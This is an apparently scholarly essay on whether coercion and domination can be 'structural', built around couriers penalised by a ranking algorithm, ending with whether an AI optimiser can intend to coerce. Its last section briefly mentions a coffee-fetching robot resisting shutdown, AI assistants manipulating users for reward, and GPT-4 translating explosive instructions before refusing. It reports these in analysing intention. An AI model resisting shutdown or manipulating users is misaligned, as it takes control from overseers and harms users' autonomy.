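*Are workers forced to sell their labor power?* (Cohen, 1985) defends the claim that each worker is free to leave the working class, because there are more ways out than workers trying to take them. But Cohen argued in 1982 that workers may be collectively unfree if they could not all leave. For example, a town might have a hundred couriers and ten vacant office jobs at 450 a week, for which only five couriers apply. A delivery firm could truthfully tell any one of the hundred that she could have a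 better job, but not that they all could.

The ranking rule works the opposite way. A demoted courier loses shifts because other couriers now rank above her. If all of them declined late work, nobody would gain rank over the others, the software would share out the daytime shifts as before, and each courier would earn 540. No courier can escape the penalty alone, but all of them together could, at least until the firm changed the rule. Part of the pressure on each courier therefore comes from the others who accept late work, although they mean her no harm and may never have met her.

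Serena Olsaretti defines voluntariness by the chooser's reasons. Bornschein (2022), in *Should Libertarians Reject the Free Market?*, quotes her definition that a choice is non-voluntary if and only if someone makes it because the alternatives she believes she faces are unacceptable. In *The Concept of Voluntariness*, Olsaretti measures acceptability by an objective standard of well-being, and going without food or shelter would clearly fall short of it.

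In one of her examples, Daisy wants to leave her city but stays because she would die crossing the desert around it. Nobody prevents her from leaving, but she does not stay voluntarily. Wendy lives behind an impenetrable barrier, so she is not free to leave, but she stays voluntarily because she is content where she is.

If the courier works late because 380 would not cover her rent and food, her choice is non-voluntary in all four versions. A colleague whose finances are just as tight, but who likes riding at night and would do it anyway, chooses voluntarily. Since beliefs count, a courier could also be working late non-voluntarily because she believes a false rumour that the software closes the accounts of people who decline.

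But nobody coerces Daisy. Olsaretti's definition covers choices that people make because they have no acceptable alternative, including those a desert forces on them. When she considers which bargains are unjust, however, she also looks at what the other party did. Her critic Gordon Barnes describes a traveller lost in the desert and a guide who lets him follow her out. The traveller has no alternative, but the guide does nothing wrong. Olsaretti accepts this, and contrasts it with a guide who helps only if the traveller agrees to work for her for ten years at subsistence wages. In her view, the second guide contributes "intentionally and avoidably" to his being forced. Bornschein doubts this, since the guide did not get him lost.

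Bornschein also points out that if courts refused to enforce every contract that someone entered for lack of an acceptable alternative, very poor people could hardly make binding contracts and would find it even harder to escape poverty. Similarly, cancelling the courier's late shifts because she did not choose them freely would cost her 60 a week. She would gain more from being able to decline them safely.

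### Poverty and clinical trials

The term "structural coercion" comes from medical ethics. Fisher (2013) introduced it in *Structural Coercion and the Power of Social and Economic Context* to describe how social, economic and political conditions compel people to enrol in clinical research. She built on the work of Paul Farmer, who used "structural violence" to mean social arrangements that injure people. *Structural coercion in the context of community engagement in global health research* gives the example of poverty and gender inequality making someone more susceptible to HIV.

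Ethics boards usually look for coercion in the dealings between a researcher and a participant. Fisher argues that this misses patterns in who takes part. Kingori's *The 'empty choice'* discusses Fisher's work and explains that, for poor Americans without universal healthcare, a trial may be one of the more accessible sources of treatment or income. *Research payment and its social justice concerns* (2019) says that some people even treat phase I trials, which test the safety of new drugs, as a job. Healthy volunteers can earn substantial sums from these trials. A board could examine every conversation and consent form in such a trial and find no threat, without learning why the volunteers took part.

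However, in a passage that Kingori quotes, Fisher adds that people may turn to research to *reduce* the threat poverty poses to them. The volunteer and the courier both act under economic pressure, but only the courier's comes partly from the organisation she is dealing with. She could decline late work and earn 540 instead of 380 if the ranking rule disappeared, whereas ending the trial would leave the volunteer still poor and without what may be her best option.

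Many bioethicists reject Fisher's usage. For example, *Misconceptions about coercion and undue influence* holds that payment never coerces, because coercion is a threat of harm and payment is an offer. Millum and Garnett (2019), in *How Payment for Research Participation Can Be Coercive*, take a middle position. They argue that offering payment does not normally undermine consent the way a threat does, but that it sometimes subjects a person to someone else's will, which is bad for her even if her consent remains valid.

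The term can also be applied so broadly that it is fair to ask what it excludes. *'Guidance should have been there 15 years ago'*, a case study of medical research in Malawi, reports disagreement over whether giving trial participants extra healthcare could amount to structural coercion. Many interviewees thought it did not, because participants were informed and had volunteered, but others thought it might to some extent.

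### The kidney objection

In *Are markets coercive?*, the philosopher Matt Zwolinski (2026) criticizes Hale's reasoning, which he says rests on three features of property: the owner has a right to exclude others, the state enforces that right, and using it narrows other people's options. Rights over one's own body have all three features. The state punishes anyone who takes a kidney by force, and a person who keeps both kidneys leaves a dying patient with fewer options. So if a factory owner coerces workers by keeping them out, someone who refuses to donate a kidney coerces the patient, which Zwolinski takes to show that Hale's reasoning is wrong.

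One could reply that Hale's argument may cover only powers that the law creates, since he described the power to withhold labour as something the law neither creates nor destroys. Zwolinski gives three answers. First, Hale calls the withholding of labour coercive in the same passage. Second, states also enforce rights against assault, and more severely than rights against trespass. Third, exempting "natural" powers would require a judgment about which exclusions are legitimate, which Hale wanted to avoid.

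A flat refusal to give a kidney differs from Hale's case, though. Hale's worker does what an owner wants in order to escape the ban on using the owner's property, whereas the patient does nothing that anyone demands. A closer parallel would be a man who will give up his kidney only in exchange for the patient's house, and calling that coercive is less absurd. But Zwolinski also mentions a person who refuses to work without pay. That person does make a demand, and Hale openly accepts that workers coerce employers this way.

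Hale's view is consistent, but if wages, rents and the price of peanuts all involve coercion, calling a job coercive gives nobody a reason to object to it. Hale also thought that transferring control of a factory from its owner to public officials or a union would leave the amount of government-backed constraint unchanged. He added that people might end up with more or less actual power to act on their own initiative, so he could compare economic systems by that power rather than by how much they coerce.

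Writers on the left and on the "post-liberal" right have recently revived Hale's argument, and Zwolinski thinks they use it in two incompatible ways. They condemn markets as coercive, and they also defend regulation by replying that markets are just as coercive as regulation is. The condemnation works only if some arrangements are more seriously coercive than others, and Hale's concept of coercion gives no way to tell which ones are.

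### Grading the courier's case

Zwolinski's solution is to separate identifying coercion from judging how much it matters. He identifies it without moral premises: human agents coerce when they restrict someone's options by using power that an institution backs. A zoning law that blocks a road is coercive in this sense, and a landslide that blocks it is not. He then grades the coercion by three factors:

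- how important the lost options are
- what alternatives remain
- how directly someone compels the person, and whether she is subject to his arbitrary will

A company town with one employer and subsistence wages scores high on all three. A competitive labour market with decent pay and unemployment insurance scores much lower, although property still restricts what people can do. In an online summary of the paper, Zwolinski credits such markets with "expanding alternatives, protecting vital interests, and dispersing power".

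The proposal has some gaps. A reader of the summary objected that a bandit coerces his victim without any institution behind him. The kidney case is also awkward, because the patient stands to lose her life and may have no alternative, so her case scores high on two of the three factors. Zwolinski can call the coercion trivial only by comparing it with what would end it, which is cutting open an unwilling donor. He does defend bodily rights by that sort of comparison, but it means the three factors cannot settle the case alone. He also offers no rule for weighing the factors against each other.

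They are still useful for version 4, where the seriousness of the pressure depends on how many firms have adopted the rule.

| Firms with the rule | Earnings if she declines | Compared with the 400 she needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 540 | 140 more |
| One | 500 | 100 more |
| Two | 460 | 60 more |
| Three | 420 | 20 more |
| Four | 380 | 20 less |

With all four rules in force, she stands to lose as much as in version 1, and her alternatives are as bad. Version 4 is less serious on the remaining factor, since no firm can take more than 40 from her for declining. On the graded view, the coercion in version 4 would be somewhat less serious than in version 1 and much more serious than in a market where only one firm has such a rule. A weekly benefit of 20 for couriers who decline would bring her back to 400 and make the coercion less serious, even if no firm changed anything.

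The firms also have more power than they first appear to have in version 4. If any one of them repealed its rule while the other three kept theirs, she would have 420, which is enough to live on. Each firm can therefore restore her acceptable alternative by itself, and a firm that knows this cannot easily call the result an accident of the market.

If sixteen firms took 10 each, the total would still be 160, but a single repeal would leave her with 390, which is still too little. No firm alone could give her an acceptable alternative, though each would have contributed to the shortfall. *Elicitory Structural Power and Agential Power* (2025) defends the general idea that someone can play a causal role in an outcome without making a difference to it. If there is coercion without a coercer, the sixteen firms are a better example of it than the four.

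### Three claims about structures

People who say that coercion is "structural" may be making any of three claims:

1. Structures cause coercion, by leading people or firms to coerce others.
2. Structures make coercion possible, by giving someone the power to coerce.
3. Structures coerce, without any agent who does the coercing.

Competition would cause coercion if, for example, the fourth firm adopted its rule only because it was losing late-evening trade to the other three. The firm itself would still impose the penalty. Determining whether markets push firms into such rules requires evidence about how firms behave, which the arguments about property and voluntariness do not supply.

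These arguments do strongly support the claim that structures make coercion possible. Property law gives Hale's owners something to withhold. Zimmerman's employer can pay a pittance because the islander cannot leave, and McGregor makes dependence a condition of coercive bargaining power. The courier could afford a penalty of 160 if rent and food cost her 300 a week instead of 400. Defenders of intent-based accounts can accept all of this, since a robber also depends on circumstances, such as an empty street.

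Showing that structures themselves coerce is much harder. Cohen gives good reason to think that workers can be forced to work for someone or other even when no particular employer forces them, and Olsaretti gives good reason to think that choices can be non-voluntary when nobody is applying pressure. Neither conclusion establishes coercion without a further step. Otherwise, the desert that keeps Daisy from leaving her city in Olsaretti's example would be coercing her. Fisher takes that step largely by widening the meaning of "coercion". Ann Cudd comes closer to arguing for it. As Anderson's entry explains, her kind of account attributes workers' lack of better options to the structure of capitalism and not to what capitalists intend. But the account still involves owners who restrict access to land and materials, so it more clearly removes the need for their intentions than the need for the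 owners themselves.

The missing premise is that arrangements made by people can coerce even if nobody uses them to get anyone to do anything. One reason to accept it is that people maintain property laws and labour markets and could change them, which is not true of a desert. But this may show only that people are responsible for the hardship, as the lorry driver was for the walker's detour.

The claim that the courier is coerced into late shifts does not depend on the premise that conditions can coerce by themselves, because even in version 4 firms penalise her for declining. The claim that she is coerced into doing paid work at all may depend on it. Olsaretti distinguishes "primary" choices, such as whether to work for wages, from "secondary" ones, such as which employer to work for. No firm demands that the courier deliver meals for a living, but she needs 400 a week and owns nothing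 that would bring it in. If that need coerces her into paid work, it does so without anyone coercing her.

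## Can people be dominated when no one dominates them?

The courier goes to the delivery firms because she needs 400 a week. That need is separate from what a firm can do to her once she works for it, which is the main concern of philosophers who call themselves republicans, after the Roman republic. Roman writers contrasted the free person with the slave, who lived at the will of a *dominus*, or master, even if the master was kind. Philip Pettit and Frank Lovett have built a modern political theory around that contrast. Lovett, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writes that "to be dominated is to have a master". A master is someone who *can* interfere at will, so domination requires a dominator, but the dominator need not intend to pressure anyone. Critics of Pettit and Lovett reply that people can live in servitude even if no particular person is their master.

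### Power that no one has to use

Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026) starts with a single choice among several options. Another agent interferes with that choice by removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The agent dominates the choice if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does, as with a friendly landlord who could evict his tenant.

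Pettit thinks such a power gives a person serious cause for complaint only if it is a power over her basic liberties, the choices that matter for living well in her society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. In his view, she has enough protection if she can look other people in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to them because of what they could do to her.

This makes versions 2 and 3 of the courier's case easy to decide. The firm ranks her, it can increase the penalty for declining late work in any week it chooses, and her best other job pays only 350. If nothing stops the firm from doing this, it dominates her. The firm's reason for keeping the penalty in version 2 makes no difference, and neither does the fact that nobody noticed it in version 3. A contract that forbids such penalties could stop the firm, but only if she can enforce it. In version 3, she would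 have to prove that the software demoted her for declining, which even the firm doesn't know.

The verdicts come so easily because they do not depend on the penalty at all. What the courier would earn and what the firm is able to do can vary independently:

| Arrangement | Earnings if she declines | Can the firm change it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| No ranking rule, but nothing prevents one | 540 | Yes |
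| No ranking rule, and an enforceable agreement forbids one | 540 | No |
| A ranking rule that the firm may alter | 380 | Yes |
| A ranking rule fixed by an enforceable agreement | 380 | No |

A firm can dominate the courier without coercing her. If it has no ranking rule but could introduce one tomorrow, it still dominates her, even though she can now decline late shifts without a penalty. A firm that has bound itself to a fixed penalty of 160 puts as much pressure on her as before but has less power over her.

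In his earlier work, Lovett held that power dominates unless effective and publicly known rules, procedures or goals reliably constrain it. He even accepted that if officials had kept strictly to explicit rules, apartheid might have stopped being a system of domination, though it would have remained oppressive. Pettit also wants the people subject to a power to have some control over it, so an agreement that the firm drafted alone would not satisfy him. An optimiser that can rewrite its own unpublished rule fails both Lovett's test and Pettit's.

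### What a dominator has to know

In Pettit's current account, the victim need not know that anyone dominates her, but the dominator must know that it has the power. If an agent has the means to interfere but doesn't realise it, it has a material power, but not "a power of interference, period". The firm in version 3 meets the knowledge condition because it knows that it runs the ranking, even if it does not know what the optimiser has done with the ranking.

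Suppose a café owner rents scheduling software with a default setting that demotes staff who turn down late shifts, and he does not know the setting exists. On Pettit's account, he does not dominate his staff through that setting until he finds out about it. This is an awkward result, because the staff lose the same evenings either way, and he could avoid dominating them in this respect by never opening the settings page.

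Pettit's earlier work seems to count more people as dominators. The political theorist Alex Gourevitch, whose reading of it appears in Bryan (2022), *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, takes it to include anyone who "ought to have known" that he could interfere. The café owner would then resemble John, who threw away the treadmill's booklet unread. Pettit wanted some condition of this kind because, he argued in 1997, if people could interfere with others without intending to, we would lose the distinction between protecting people from one another and protecting them from chance, incapacity and scarcity.

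### When several firms make one master

In version 4, each of the four firms controls a penalty of 40. Each has some power over the courier, but she does not depend on any one of them, and Pettit thinks people may not need protection against relatively trivial penalties. We could say the firms dominate her with the combined penalty of 160 only if we treated them as a single agent.

A definition of domination can easily be too broad. Keith Dowding pointed out that some coalition of other people could always stop you from doing what you want, whoever you are. If that were enough for domination, everyone would always be dominated, and it would make little sense to call domination an injustice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the problem of "cheap domination".

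Pettit and Christian List tried to avoid the problem by counting a group as able to dominate only if it is an organised agent, which the students in an ordinary classroom are not. Thomas Simpson objected that republicans rely on citizens to keep their government in check, if necessary by protesting in the streets, and a crowd of protesters is not an organised agent either. If such a crowd can have the power to check a government, it is hard to see why a crowd of students could not have the power to dominate their professor.

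Lovett argues that a group can dominate if its members are already poised to act together, and he calls such a group a latent team. When a homeless man walks into an expensive restaurant to use the toilet, the diners have made no agreement to exclude him, but anyone who tells him to leave can count on the support of the other diners and the staff. A class is not a latent team against its lecturer, because a student who charged at the lectern could not expect the other students to follow.

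Pettit gives a similar example of a café full of hostile racists. They dominate a newcomer if each knows he has the others' support. If each thinks he is the only hostile one, a dominating group could form, but no existing agent can yet interfere. In that case, the newcomer has reason to worry only to the extent that such a group is likely to form. If a group already has the power to interfere, he has a complaint even if it will probably leave him alone.

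Pettit has also widened his idea of which groups can dominate. A local council can work out a plan for whatever danger comes up, whereas the lifesavers it hires have ready-made plans for a few emergencies, such as a swimmer with cramp. He previously denied that a team like the lifesavers had a will. He now sets that restriction aside and says that the lifesavers would dominate beachgoers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim.

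The firms in version 4 are not even this organised, because each adopted its rule without consulting the others. But that could easily change. If they shared their rankings to keep late shifts filled, and each expected the others to demote any courier it demoted, they would be a lot like the lifesavers, with a common goal and a ready response. Any one of them could then threaten the courier with the whole 160. An auditor would therefore need to find out whether the firms exchange data, even if they have never discussed the courier or anyone like her.

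Without such an arrangement, Pettit and Lovett cannot blame any master for the 160. Bryan notes that both regard competitive markets as a model of non-domination, because a worker can leave an employer who tries to exploit her. Having four employers protects the courier from each of them individually, but not from a rule that all four have adopted.

### Having to find a master

Gourevitch's criticism of this view draws on the "labor republicans" of the nineteenth-century United States. Because a few people owned the land, tools and materials, one of their journals said, "the worker cannot produce without giving himself a boss, or master". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the argument. Before the courier signs up with anyone, no particular boss has power over her. But she cannot reasonably refuse to work for some boss who will dominate her, because she has no other way to earn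 a living. Since she has no boss yet, her lack of freedom to refuse must be due to the way society is organised.

Gourevitch's argument does not require a single master. As Bryan explains it, workers are subject to "many masters" (the owners of productive property), and other people who support the existing distribution also play a part. None of these people need to aim to pressure any worker or even know who she is. It is enough that they intend to defend private ownership as it stands. Even someone who lives off a few shares and votes for the party that protects them might have that intention.

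Much then depends on when a worker has "no reasonable alternative". Tom O'Shea, another republican, objected that Gourevitch leaves this vague, for example about the self-employed or someone who could live off wealthy relatives for a while. Bryan turns to Cohen, who holds that an option is not acceptable if it is both worse than what the person is doing and particularly bad. Cohen compares options by expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Olsaretti instead suggests that an option is unacceptable if it means sacrificing a basic need.

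Bryan expects the two standards to agree in most cases, but they can differ. Suppose the courier could leave to repair bicycles, with an equal chance of making 700 or 200 a week. If we treat pay as utility, this option has an expected value of 450, above the 400 she needs, but half the time she couldn't cover her rent and food. She may therefore have a reasonable alternative to delivering meals by Cohen's standard, but arguably not by Olsaretti's.

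Having a reasonable alternative is still not enough, in Bryan's view. Imagine that the courier gets a grant and starts her own delivery business, so that she no longer has a boss. Her customers order through an app, and the companies that run the app stores decide whether to list it and what share of the revenue to take. Bryan therefore adds an "independent production criterion", which involves two questions:

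- How far does she rely on other people's cooperation or permission to meet her needs by working?
- How far does anything force their decisions, and the terms they set, to take account of her interests?

In Bryan's view, relying on others, as almost everyone does, is not objectionable in itself. It becomes dependence, and so domination, when nothing forces those others to take account of the person's interests. Cohen gave the example of a garment worker who has to own her sewing machine to get the job, but can use it to make a living only by working for a capitalist. Much the same is true of the courier's bicycle. Cities can also be dependent in this way. When Amazon was choosing a site for its second headquarters in 2017, 238 American cities made pitches, with offers that included tax incentives, an exclusive airport lounge and renamed streets.

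Bryan's account still involves agents, since someone has to grant or refuse permission, but it needs neither intention nor the knowledge that Pettit requires. Dependence can exist even when the owners do not recognise their power, and even between people who have never heard of each other. On this account, the café owner dominates his staff through the setting he has never seen, and the courier in version 4 is dominated because she lives by the permission of four firms that need not consider her when they set their terms.

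Bryan's view seems better at explaining what is wrong with the café workers' position, because their evenings are no more secure if their boss doesn't know he can take advantage of them. It is less clear that we should call him their master. Pettit could say that the workers are badly exposed, but that domination begins when someone knows he can take advantage of this. The dispute is partly about how broadly to define domination. *Structural domination in the labor market (2022)* sides with the critics and finds the republican principle too narrow.

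### Markets and social standing

Some critics argue that domination doesn't require a dominating agent. William Clare Roberts finds in Marx the idea that market forces themselves dominate. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a producer in a market, like a slave, cannot act on her own judgment. The slave depends on his master's will, while the producer must make whatever is most profitable or go out of business. She also cannot effectively contest the market from within, because offering a better or cheaper product only adds to the pressure on everyone else.

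This fits version 4 better than Gourevitch's argument does. A manager may think the ranking rule is unfair and still keep it because his firm would lose its late-evening trade to the other three. The market would then dominate both him and the courier. But it would also dominate the owner of a profitable firm who would rather make something less lucrative, and that is close to cheap domination. Roberts could reply that domination comes in degrees and that the courier has much more to lose. But she has more to lose because she owns so little, so the reply returns to Gourevitch's point about property.

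Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan locate domination in unequal standing before laws, norms and customs. Gädeke asks whether a mugger dominates his victim. If the mugger has just escaped from slavery in the American South and his victim is an elderly slaveholder, he can for the moment do what he likes to the old man. But the law and most of the people around them still treat the mugger as property, so he is more plausibly the one who is dominated. Gädeke calls his power over the slaveholder merely "opportunistic". Pettit disagrees, holding that a mugger dominates his victim while he has the chance to interfere.

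Gädeke accepts that individuals can dominate one another, but only where norms authorise it. Hasan says that individuals as such never dominate. Both think that the norms themselves dominate people, and that those who uphold the norms are too numerous and too uncoordinated to count as a team. Most white southerners, for example, maintained Jim Crow in the course of being parents, teachers or salesmen, without needing to organise. Similarly, a woman may avoid every relationship that would give a particular man power over her and still have no say in what her society requires of her.

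On this view, whether the courier is dominated depends on whether couriers have a lower standing than other people. Her four penalties do not amount to domination just because they add up to 160. Couriers might have a lower standing if, for example, the law gave employees a hearing before a demotion but refused one to contractors. The courier would then be dominated even in a week when no firm penalised her.

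Republicans have a standard reply, which Hasan calls the "facilitation view": structures give some people power over others, but only people dominate. This works well for Václav Havel's example of a grocer in communist Czechoslovakia who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. He helps to keep his neighbours in line, but we can say that the regime dominates them partly through him. The reply works less well for Sharon Krause's example of her mother telling her to take smaller, more "ladylike" steps. Nobody had ordered her mother to do this, and it seems wrong to call her mother the master. Hasan also objects that the facilitation view leaves no essential difference between a slaveholder, who uses law and custom, and a back-alley bandit, who uses a gun, since both can interfere as they please.

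The disagreement matters less in practice than one might expect, because Pettit does not think that every complaint needs an offender. A new technology may make people's hard-earned skills redundant without anyone intending it. Those people can still complain to the state, which can put things right even if it did not cause the problem. The state should support them, partly so that nobody can use their plight to make them accept a contract that would let him dominate them. Pettit says we can criticise a society for failing to do this without thinking that there are grounds for blaming anyone. He could therefore agree with Bryan that the law should protect the courier in version 4.

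The remaining question is whether she is dominated before anyone has the power to take advantage of her. Pettit has a good case that the 160 does not make her dominated, because no agent can impose or withdraw it. The worry about counting too much as domination is also most serious for Roberts, whose argument covers nearly everyone who sells anything. It is less serious for Bryan, because the second part of his test gives a reason to exclude ordinary reliance on plumbers and shops.

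### Who stands behind the algorithm?

Writers on algorithms have mostly identified a dominator, usually a company. In *Algorithmic domination in the gig economy*, Muldoon and Raekstad (2022) consider delivery riders and ride-hail drivers whose tasks, routes and pay may all come from an app. They say that a person is subject to algorithmic domination if she is under a dominating power and an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how that power operates. "Directly" means that the algorithm can instruct her without a human interpreting the instruction or making the decision.

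The power still belongs to the bosses. Muldoon and Raekstad argue that owners and managers act together as a group agent, who share beliefs and jointly intend to use a particular system to control work. They do not have to intend each thing the system does, so the account easily covers version 3. The optimiser has made it worse for her to decline late shifts, and the firm has the power to do that to her whether or not it has noticed. Muldoon and Raekstad describe this as an extension of powers bosses already had, such as controlling information, allocating tasks, and rewarding or punishing workers. Software lets them intervene in more detail than a human supervisor could.

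They allow that an impersonal automated system might dominate people in other cases, but they do not give gig work as an example. In their view, the technology is not what makes gig work dominating. A cooperative owned by its couriers might be able to use algorithms without dominating anyone. If its optimiser produced the same penalty of 160, the members could find it and vote to remove it. This would not help a courier whose colleagues like evening work and outvote her every time.

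Software may also change how being under someone's power feels. Pettit was replying to the philosopher Niko Kolodny, who thinks the more basic complaint is subordination, which means being ranked beneath another person. Kolodny considers it a kind of category mistake to say that someone is inferior to a collective body such as the state, and presumably the same is true of an app. Subordination also requires that the people involved notice the difference in power. A courier who never meets a manager may therefore feel less subordinate than one whose supervisor shouts at her, although on Pettit's view their firms may dominate both couriers equally.

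According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernd Hoeksema (2023) goes further and argues that domination in digital space is better understood structurally than in terms of individual agents. On this reading, people are dominated partly by the arrangement that makes them depend on digital platforms, whoever owns the platforms. Bryan's app stores make this view attractive. Their owners' power comes partly from network effects, which make a platform more valuable as more people use it. If one owner sold its store to another, developers would be as dependent as before. But the new owner would still set the terms, so the example shows that removing one dominator may not end the domination, not that domination can exist without a dominator.

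Maas (2025), in *Freedom in the Digital Age*, considers AI systems in sectors such as healthcare and public administration. Here the dominators are the companies and agencies that develop and deploy a system, and they dominate its users and the other people it affects. Maas gives three reasons:

- Developers and deployers make the important decisions about the system.
- Technical limits, such as the difficulty of explaining a model's outputs, make it hard to hold anyone accountable.
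- Social and economic structures strengthen the developers and make it harder for other people to challenge them.

If a hospital cannot explain why a model gave a patient low priority, she will find it harder to contest the decision, which makes the hospital's power less accountable. But if the developer cannot predict what the model will do to her, the developer can hardly interfere with her *at will*, as Pettit requires. The developer does have other powers that meet his condition, such as deciding what to train the model for or when to withdraw it. The model's opacity itself looks more like Bryan's dependence than like having a master.

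Maas distinguishes interpersonal domination, in which someone is subject to an AI system, from systemic domination, which is embedded in social and economic structures. Maas thinks the underlying problem is that companies can innovate with very little regulation, which leaves citizens vulnerable to whatever those companies build.

Maas proposes to "design for non-domination". Inviting users to take part in the design is not enough if the developers decide whom to invite and which suggestions to follow. Maas compares this to living under a benevolent dictator, who may treat people well but doesn't guarantee that he will continue. One suggestion is a law requiring design teams to include an independent person trained to involve the people affected. Developers would have to disclose what those people told them and how they used it, and participants could contest the result. Maas also considers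 different forms of ownership, including cooperatives, because better design cannot by itself change who controls the data and computing power. In version 4, all four firms could consult their couriers in this way, but each consultation would still be about a penalty of 40.

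## Could the AI system itself be the coercer?

In version 3 of the courier's case, nobody at the firm aimed to penalise couriers for declining late shifts, but the optimiser learned to do it. If a program can have aims, the optimiser may be an agent with that aim, even though it isn't a person.

Some writers treat the software as a means, like a lock on a door, so that only the people who design or own it can coerce anyone. Others attribute intentions to the software in a functional sense, which depends on how its behaviour responds to outcomes and not on whether it is conscious. The intention to coerce could also belong to the organisation, with the software as one of its working parts.

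### The system as a means

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, consider a shopping assistant that refuses to buy meat because of a norm its developer gave it. If this coerces the customer, they argue, the primary coercer is whoever chose the norm, and the AI is "only the means of (potential) coercion". Indirect coercion can still be real, as when an abusive partner limits what someone can do with her bank account and the bank's computer declines her payments.

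Whether the assistant's refusal coerces the customer depends on what else he can do. If he can easily use another assistant or go to a butcher, Steingrüber and Baum think the refusal coerces him no more than a vegan supermarket does. It might coerce him if the assistant had become the standard way to shop and buying meat without it was very difficult. One remedy is therefore to keep several assistants with different norms available.

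This test does not depend on the developer's purpose. A company might rule out meat to avoid complaints, without thinking about what any customer eats, and still coerce a customer who had nowhere else to shop. So if we treat AI as a means, coercion can happen without intent, but there is always a coercer.

The view fits version 1 well, because the manager chose the rule and the software only applies it. It fits version 3 less well, because the firm chose a goal and let the optimiser change the rankings, but did not choose the penalty. Suppose a man sends his dog to fetch a stick, and the dog pulls one out of a child's hands. The man used the dog to get a stick, but it would be odd to say he meant to take the child's. Calling the dog a means does not explain where the plan to take that stick came from.

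### A definition of intention for machines

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention in a way that software could satisfy. Roughly, an agent intends to cause an outcome with its action if another action would be just as good for the agent if it were guaranteed to produce the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would have no reason to water them, so she intends their growth.

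The definition separates aims from side effects. Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing the fire will also destroy Alice's car. If the insurer were going to pay him anyway, he would not start the fire, so he intends to get the money. He would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend to destroy it. The definition draws the line between purpose and knowledge, as the *Model Penal Code* does, unlike the House of Lords in *Woollin*.

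An agent also intends the steps it needs to reach its goal. A robot that fetches coffee intends to get the beans and operate the machine. If it resists being switched off because it could not otherwise deliver the coffee, it intends that resistance too.

The formal version compares the policy an agent follows, π, with an alternative, π′. It takes a set of outcomes, Y, and fixes them under π′ as they would have been under π. The agent intends those outcomes if

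expected utility of π ≤ expected utility of π′ with Y fixed,

and if no smaller set would satisfy the inequality. Without that last condition, side effects could get in by being added to the list. Someone who gives to charity to help people also ends up on the mailing list for a newsletter, but the newsletter is no part of the reason for giving.

To apply this to version 3, suppose the firm has 40 late deliveries a week if the optimiser demotes couriers who decline late shifts and 70 if it does not. The optimiser's score depends only on the number of late deliveries.

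| What is guaranteed without demotion | Late deliveries | As good as demoting? | Does the optimiser intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70 | No | |
| Late deliveries stay at 40 | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Couriers accept the late shifts | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Declining costs a courier 160 for some other reason | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| A courier who has already declined misses her rent | 70 | No | No |

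By this definition, the optimiser intends to pressure couriers into accepting late shifts by penalising those who decline, but it does not intend the resulting harm, such as a courier missing her rent. The same is true of the manager in version 1.

But the result depends on why demotion works. Perhaps couriers who decline late shifts also tend to be slow, and demoting them gives the busy daytime shifts to faster riders. Then even if everyone were certain to accept late shifts, the optimiser would have the same reason to demote these couriers, and the pressure would be a side effect. The firm could test this by paying a bonus large enough to fill every late shift while the optimiser keeps learning. If the penalty disappears, the optimiser was probably using it to fill the shifts.

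Ward and colleagues propose this kind of behavioural test because it is hard to examine what a real system represents internally. They tried it on OpenAI's language model GPT-4. When a user wrote that he thought he was having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, GPT-4 told him to get emergency help and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this change as evidence that GPT-4 intended him to seek medical help.

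The test can mislead because guaranteeing one outcome often changes something else too. In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him, but the model may not have recognised what the instructions were for until he named the explosive, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm. Similarly, the firm's bonus might attract faster riders, and the optimiser might drop the penalty for that reason.

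The behavioural test also attributes intentions to a great many systems. A thermostat stops heating a room that the sun is already warming, so by this test it seems to intend the room to be warm. Ward and colleagues accept that the test may be very broad, and think it is more appropriate for systems that can be better modelled as rational agents. They prove that the test matches their main definition if the system always finds the best policy when circumstances change and departs from its alternative policy only when doing so is strictly better.

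The main definition depends on the agent's own picture of the world. The paper's example is Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend to kill him that way, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Similarly, an optimiser might have learned that one setting lowers one number but have no representation of couriers. It could then pass the behavioural test without intending anything about couriers in the stricter sense.

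### An incentive is not yet an intention

One might reply that the optimiser had an incentive to penalise couriers, and that talk of intentions adds nothing. Burr, Cristianini and Ladyman (2018) described more generally how a software agent can benefit from steering its users when its reward depends on what they do. The paper lists coercion among the possible forms of interaction, along with deception, trading and nudging. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) applies the point to systems trained on human feedback. A poorly aligned system could have an incentive to manipulate its user if it would get more reward that way.

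But an incentive means only that some behaviour would be rewarded, and a system may never learn that behaviour. Micah Carroll and co-authors make this distinction in their work on manipulation. In their view, a system manipulates if it acts *as if* it were pursuing an incentive to change someone, intentionally and covertly. The incentive comes from the system's objective and surroundings, whereas the intention must be evident in its behaviour. Ward and colleagues object that the meaning of "as if" is not precisely clear, and they offer their own test to make it precise.

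An experiment with the video game CoinRun illustrates the difference. Researchers trained a program by rewarding it for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later put the coin in front of the program, it ignored the coin and kept running right. Its training gave it an incentive to get coins, but it had learned to reach the end of the level. Another program, trained with coins in many different places, did change course for the coin, so by Ward and colleagues' test it intended to get the coin.

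The same objective can also reward very different behaviour. In another of their examples, a recommender earns a point whenever a user watches something. It can earn every point by showing users what they like, or addictive material they will watch regardless. Likewise, the goal of reducing late deliveries gives any optimiser some incentive to penalise refusals, but an optimiser that found better routes first might never penalise them. The goal alone therefore does not show whether the optimiser intends to pressure anyone.

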